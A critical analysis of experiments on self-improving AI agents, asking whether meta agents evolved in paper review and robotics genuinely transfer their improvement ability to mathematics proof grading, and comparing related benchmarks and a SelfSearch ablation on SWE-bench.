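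The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit, which is good evidence that the improver itself transferred. The paper-review agent's checklists cannot explain the gains in mathematics, because the runs with only the meta agent did not have them. However, one of the five transferred task agents led to a gain of 56 points on its own, so the task agent may sometimes help.

Agents from a customised version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did not show a transferable ability to make improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had rewritten this version's diagnosis step by hand for paper review and robotics. After 50 rounds in mathematics, median accuracy was 0% (interval 0% to 2%), about the same as when the method started from its initial agent. They conclude that the earlier gains depended on the customised instructions.

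This comparison is weaker than it looks because the mathematics experiment apparently went back to the original diagnosis step, which asks for improvements in "coding ability" and expects a GitHub issue. Those unsuitable instructions could have held back even a good improver. With the same step, the Darwin Gödel Machine also had a median score of 0 in the source domains, paper review and robotics. The customised version scored 59.0% in paper review and 0.348 in robotics, not significantly below the hyperagents' 71.0% and 0.372, so people could get much of the same benefit by rewriting one prompt.

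### A starting score of zero

The initial task agent scores 0% in mathematics because it does not return grades in the required format, so this score does not measure how well its execution model, o4-mini, can judge a proof. Part of the 63-point gain must therefore come from learning to return grades in a format that the scoring program can read.

That part could be large. One discovered grader's prompt includes an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If that is right, a program that gave every solution 7 points in the correct format would score about 35%. A fairer baseline would be o4-mini with a plain prompt and a working answer format, but the closest available comparison is ProofAutoGrader, a hand-made grader that scored 67% on the same test tasks.

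Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran a search that started from ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent, which avoids the format problem. After 200 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% to 70% on the test tasks and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks that guided the search. These gains better indicate how much the improver can add to a working agent. But there was no matching search from the initial meta agent, so the transfer's contribution, if any, is unknown.

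### General method or missing information

In four of five runs, the initial meta agent produced a gain of 1 point or less after 50 rounds. This failure is odd because Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the agent's edits, and that model should have no trouble making a program return one of four grades.

A possible reason is that the model apparently has to edit the agent without being told where to find its scores or errors. In the code, as documented in Mintlify's *meta agent*, the function that runs the meta agent receives the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left, but the instruction it passes to the model mentions only the codebase. The experiment resets the meta agent every round, so no edit can fix this for later rounds.

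The transferred meta agents come from searches that could fix it. One added function reads up to ten result files and puts the success rate into the model's instruction. Other additions are more elaborate:

- A performance tracker compares the average of the last five scores with that of the five before.
- A memory file stores conclusions as well as scores. One note records that generation 55 reviewed papers accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them.
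- A check warns when one answer dominates. In one case the agent was accepting 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, and accuracy rose to 63% after the correction.
- A planning rule asks for fundamental changes while many rounds remain and for cautious fixes near the end.

None of this is specific to paper review or robotics, so it could plausibly help in mathematics. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues credit the performance tracking and memory in particular, but they base this on reading the code and did not remove the features one at a time. A simple control would be to change only the initial instruction, by adding the location of the results. If that meta agent also reached about 60%, the search would mostly have found a fix that a programmer could make in one line. If it stayed near zero, the tracker and memory would deserve much more credit.

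Another of their experiments suggests that the model often falls back on standard techniques. When hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, all five runs produced versions of the upper confidence bound, a formula that favours options with high scores or few trials. Their average score across paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule, but none of the differences were significant. The hyperagents' edits were useful and general, but people already knew the method and had a rule that worked at least as well.

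### A head start

The initial hyperagent largely catches up with transferred hyperagents if it can edit its own meta agent. After 200 rounds in mathematics, searches from the initial hyperagent reached a median of 61%, compared with 64% for searches from transferred hyperagents. The difference is three test tasks and is not significant. Transfer mainly saves time, since the transferred hyperagents had already reached 63% after 50 rounds with a fixed meta agent.

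According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' estimates, 50 rounds in mathematics take about 22 million tokens and 200 rounds about 88 million. The search that produced the transferred hyperagent took about 84 million. Using it once therefore saves at most 66 million tokens, fewer than the search took, but using it in several new domains could make up the difference. These figures are rough because the computation per round varies. An evolved meta agent can make more model calls per round than the initial one, so some of its advantage at 50 rounds may come from extra computation.

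The experiment also covers only one new domain, and grading proofs resembles reviewing papers in that both end in a choice among a few labels. A check for one dominant label is useful in both tasks but would not help with writing software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the designer model throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a meta agent developed with one model would help another write better agents. The execution model changed from GPT-4o in paper review and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in robotics to o4-mini in mathematics, but the meta agent could write new task agents to suit o4-mini.

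### Hyperagents in games and science

Hyperagents do not always improve their improver. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) examined 915 changes that hyperagents and two other methods, ACE and AHE, kept after searches on six games. About 88% affected prompts and memory, and the rest affected the code that runs the agent. None changed the improver or the improvement process, yet some agents did better on games not used in their search. A hyperagent's success in a new domain therefore does not by itself show that it has become better at improving agents.

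In *RecurSciBench* (2026), hyperagents' scores on physics tasks rose by 5.09% after a search on physics, but fell by 0.86% to 8.73% after searches on each of three other sciences. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 test tasks across the four sciences. They measure how well the finished agents do physics, not how well those agents could write a new physics agent. The hyperagents that did well in mathematics scored zero there before they began editing.

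*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) transfers a smaller part of the improver, a module that predicts the effect of a proposed change. A search on paper review and robotics produced the module, which was then used for mathematics grading. Every condition used the initial task and meta agents, which isolates the module's effect well. The paper concludes that the predictions remain useful in the new domain. However, all five transfer runs used the same module, so they cannot show whether another search would produce an equally useful one.

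### SelfSearch with a fixed improver

In SelfSearch, each revised agent normally makes the next revision. Yang and colleagues tested whether this helps by running a variant in which the initial agent made every revision. The initial agent could still read the earlier records, and each revision still built on earlier ones. The table shows how many of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks the two final agents from each search solved.

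| Models | Initial agent | Fixed improver | Evolving improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90 (75.0%) | 88 and 91 (mean 74.6%) | 93 and 90 (mean 76.2%) |
| DeepSeek | 98 (81.7%) | 99 and 102 (mean 83.8%) | 104 and 104 (mean 86.7%) |

On average, the evolving improver beats the fixed improver by 2 tasks (1.7 percentage points) with GPT and 3.5 tasks (2.9 points) with DeepSeek. The standard error of each difference is about 2 to 4 points, so these advantages are about half a standard error and one standard error, respectively. In one of the two GPT lines, the fixed improver did better by one task.

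A second variant kept the evolving improver but removed the records of earlier revisions. It averaged 74.2% with GPT and 83.8% with DeepSeek, almost the same as the variant with the fixed improver. Yang and colleagues say the results suggest that both the records and the evolving improver contribute. With both sets of models, the average was lower without the records and lower with the fixed improver, but neither effect is distinguishable from chance, and each condition was a single search.

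A small effect would not be surprising here. SelfSearch's initial improver is told where to find the earlier records and to look for the most important limitation they show, so it already has the kind of information that the initial hyperagent apparently lacked. It also has less to gain from rewriting itself.
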